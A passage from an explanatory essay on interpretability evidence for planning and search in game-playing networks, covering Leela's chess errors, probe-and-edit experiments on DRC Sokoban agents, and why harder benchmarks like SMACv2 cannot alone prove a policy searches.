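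The last layers of Leela's network favour safe moves, while the puzzle solutions often involve sacrifices. When the researchers weakened this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong. For these positions, they also ran the search that produces Leela's training targets. On average it gave 93.1% of its weight to the correct move, so the training objective wasn't the cause of the errors.

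Finding search inside a network is therefore not enough to predict its behavior. Leela's look-ahead affects the probability of each move, but other learned preferences can outweigh it, so Leela does not take every short checkmate.

### Why this is better evidence than a score

A score measures how well a policy's actions worked. In some games, a policy that always takes the same action could match a planner's score, even though it has no internal plan. The Sokoban experiments provide evidence of planning because they identify a particular plan inside the network and show that changing it changes the actions in a predictable way.

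A stored plan that causes actions is not enough to show that a policy searches. The Brute's list of moves is a plan, and editing it would change what the Brute does, but the search that produced it ended before the final game began. The evidence for search in Sokoban is that the network builds its routes during the game, drops those that are blocked and does better with more time. Part of the mechanism is also visible in the network's weights.

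Most of the evidence comes from one family of networks whose memory has the same layout as the game board, which makes plans easier to form and to find. Bush and colleagues found preliminary signs of planning in a more ordinary network with no memory between moves, where the plan develops from layer to layer. In a small version of Pac-Man, they found little trace of the forecast of the agent's steps that they had decoded in Sokoban, and had to try other versions of the forecast until they could decode one. They leave open whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

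Decoding a plan from a layer also doesn't show that the network uses the plan there. In a nine-layer version of DRC, probes for box pushes were somewhat more accurate at layer 8 than at layer 6, but edits worked much better at layer 6. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that probes can pick up channels that only correlate with the plan. For the agent's own movements, edits based on probes succeeded 20.7% of the time, compared with 53.2% for edits to the channels the researchers had identified.

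Failure to find a plan is even weaker evidence. A linear probe can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form, and researchers can only test for the kinds of plan they think of. A humanoid's network might still contain a search even if they found nothing.

### Would a harder benchmark be enough?

One might reply that these problems come from easy benchmarks. On this view, a high score should be good evidence of planning if the task is too varied for any fixed action, memorized sequence or small matrix to solve.

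A harder task can make a policy without search less likely to score well, and by Bayes' rule a good score is then stronger evidence of search. For example, SMACv2 ruled out the open-loop policies that had worked on SMAC, and no single list of moves could solve hundreds of thousands of Sokoban levels.

But a designer can only rule out shortcuts that somebody has thought of. Researchers discovered the shortcut in SMAC, whose battles seemed to require close observation, by testing policies that couldn't see the battles. Testing randomly drawn networks can reveal unexpected shortcuts, but it would miss rare ones such as the linear humanoid policy. Even arithmetic may not require a general procedure. Nikankin and colleagues (2025), cited by Sandmann and colleagues, found that networks can solve arithmetic problems with a collection of rules of thumb.

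A proof that a game is hard doesn't show that a policy that plays it well is searching or planning, either. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which means roughly that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. But that result is about the hardest levels on boards of unlimited size. Good rules of thumb may still solve most 8-by-8 levels with four boxes.

A smaller version of DRC can score well without showing one sign of planning, a large improvement when it waits before acting. A single-layer version solved 84.9% of new levels, but five waiting steps raised its success on medium-difficulty levels by only 0.8 percentage points. The nine-layer version solved 94.2% and gained 5.3 points. The single-layer network also had decodable plans that affected its actions, so the small gain doesn't show that it wasn't planning.

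A test aimed at a particular mechanism can provide better evidence than one that is merely harder. The corridor levels are small and their solution is obvious to a person, but they showed that the network needed more time when it had to plan further ahead. A harder set of chess puzzles might be less informative, because including more sacrifices would lower Leela's score even in positions where the network had already found the winning move.
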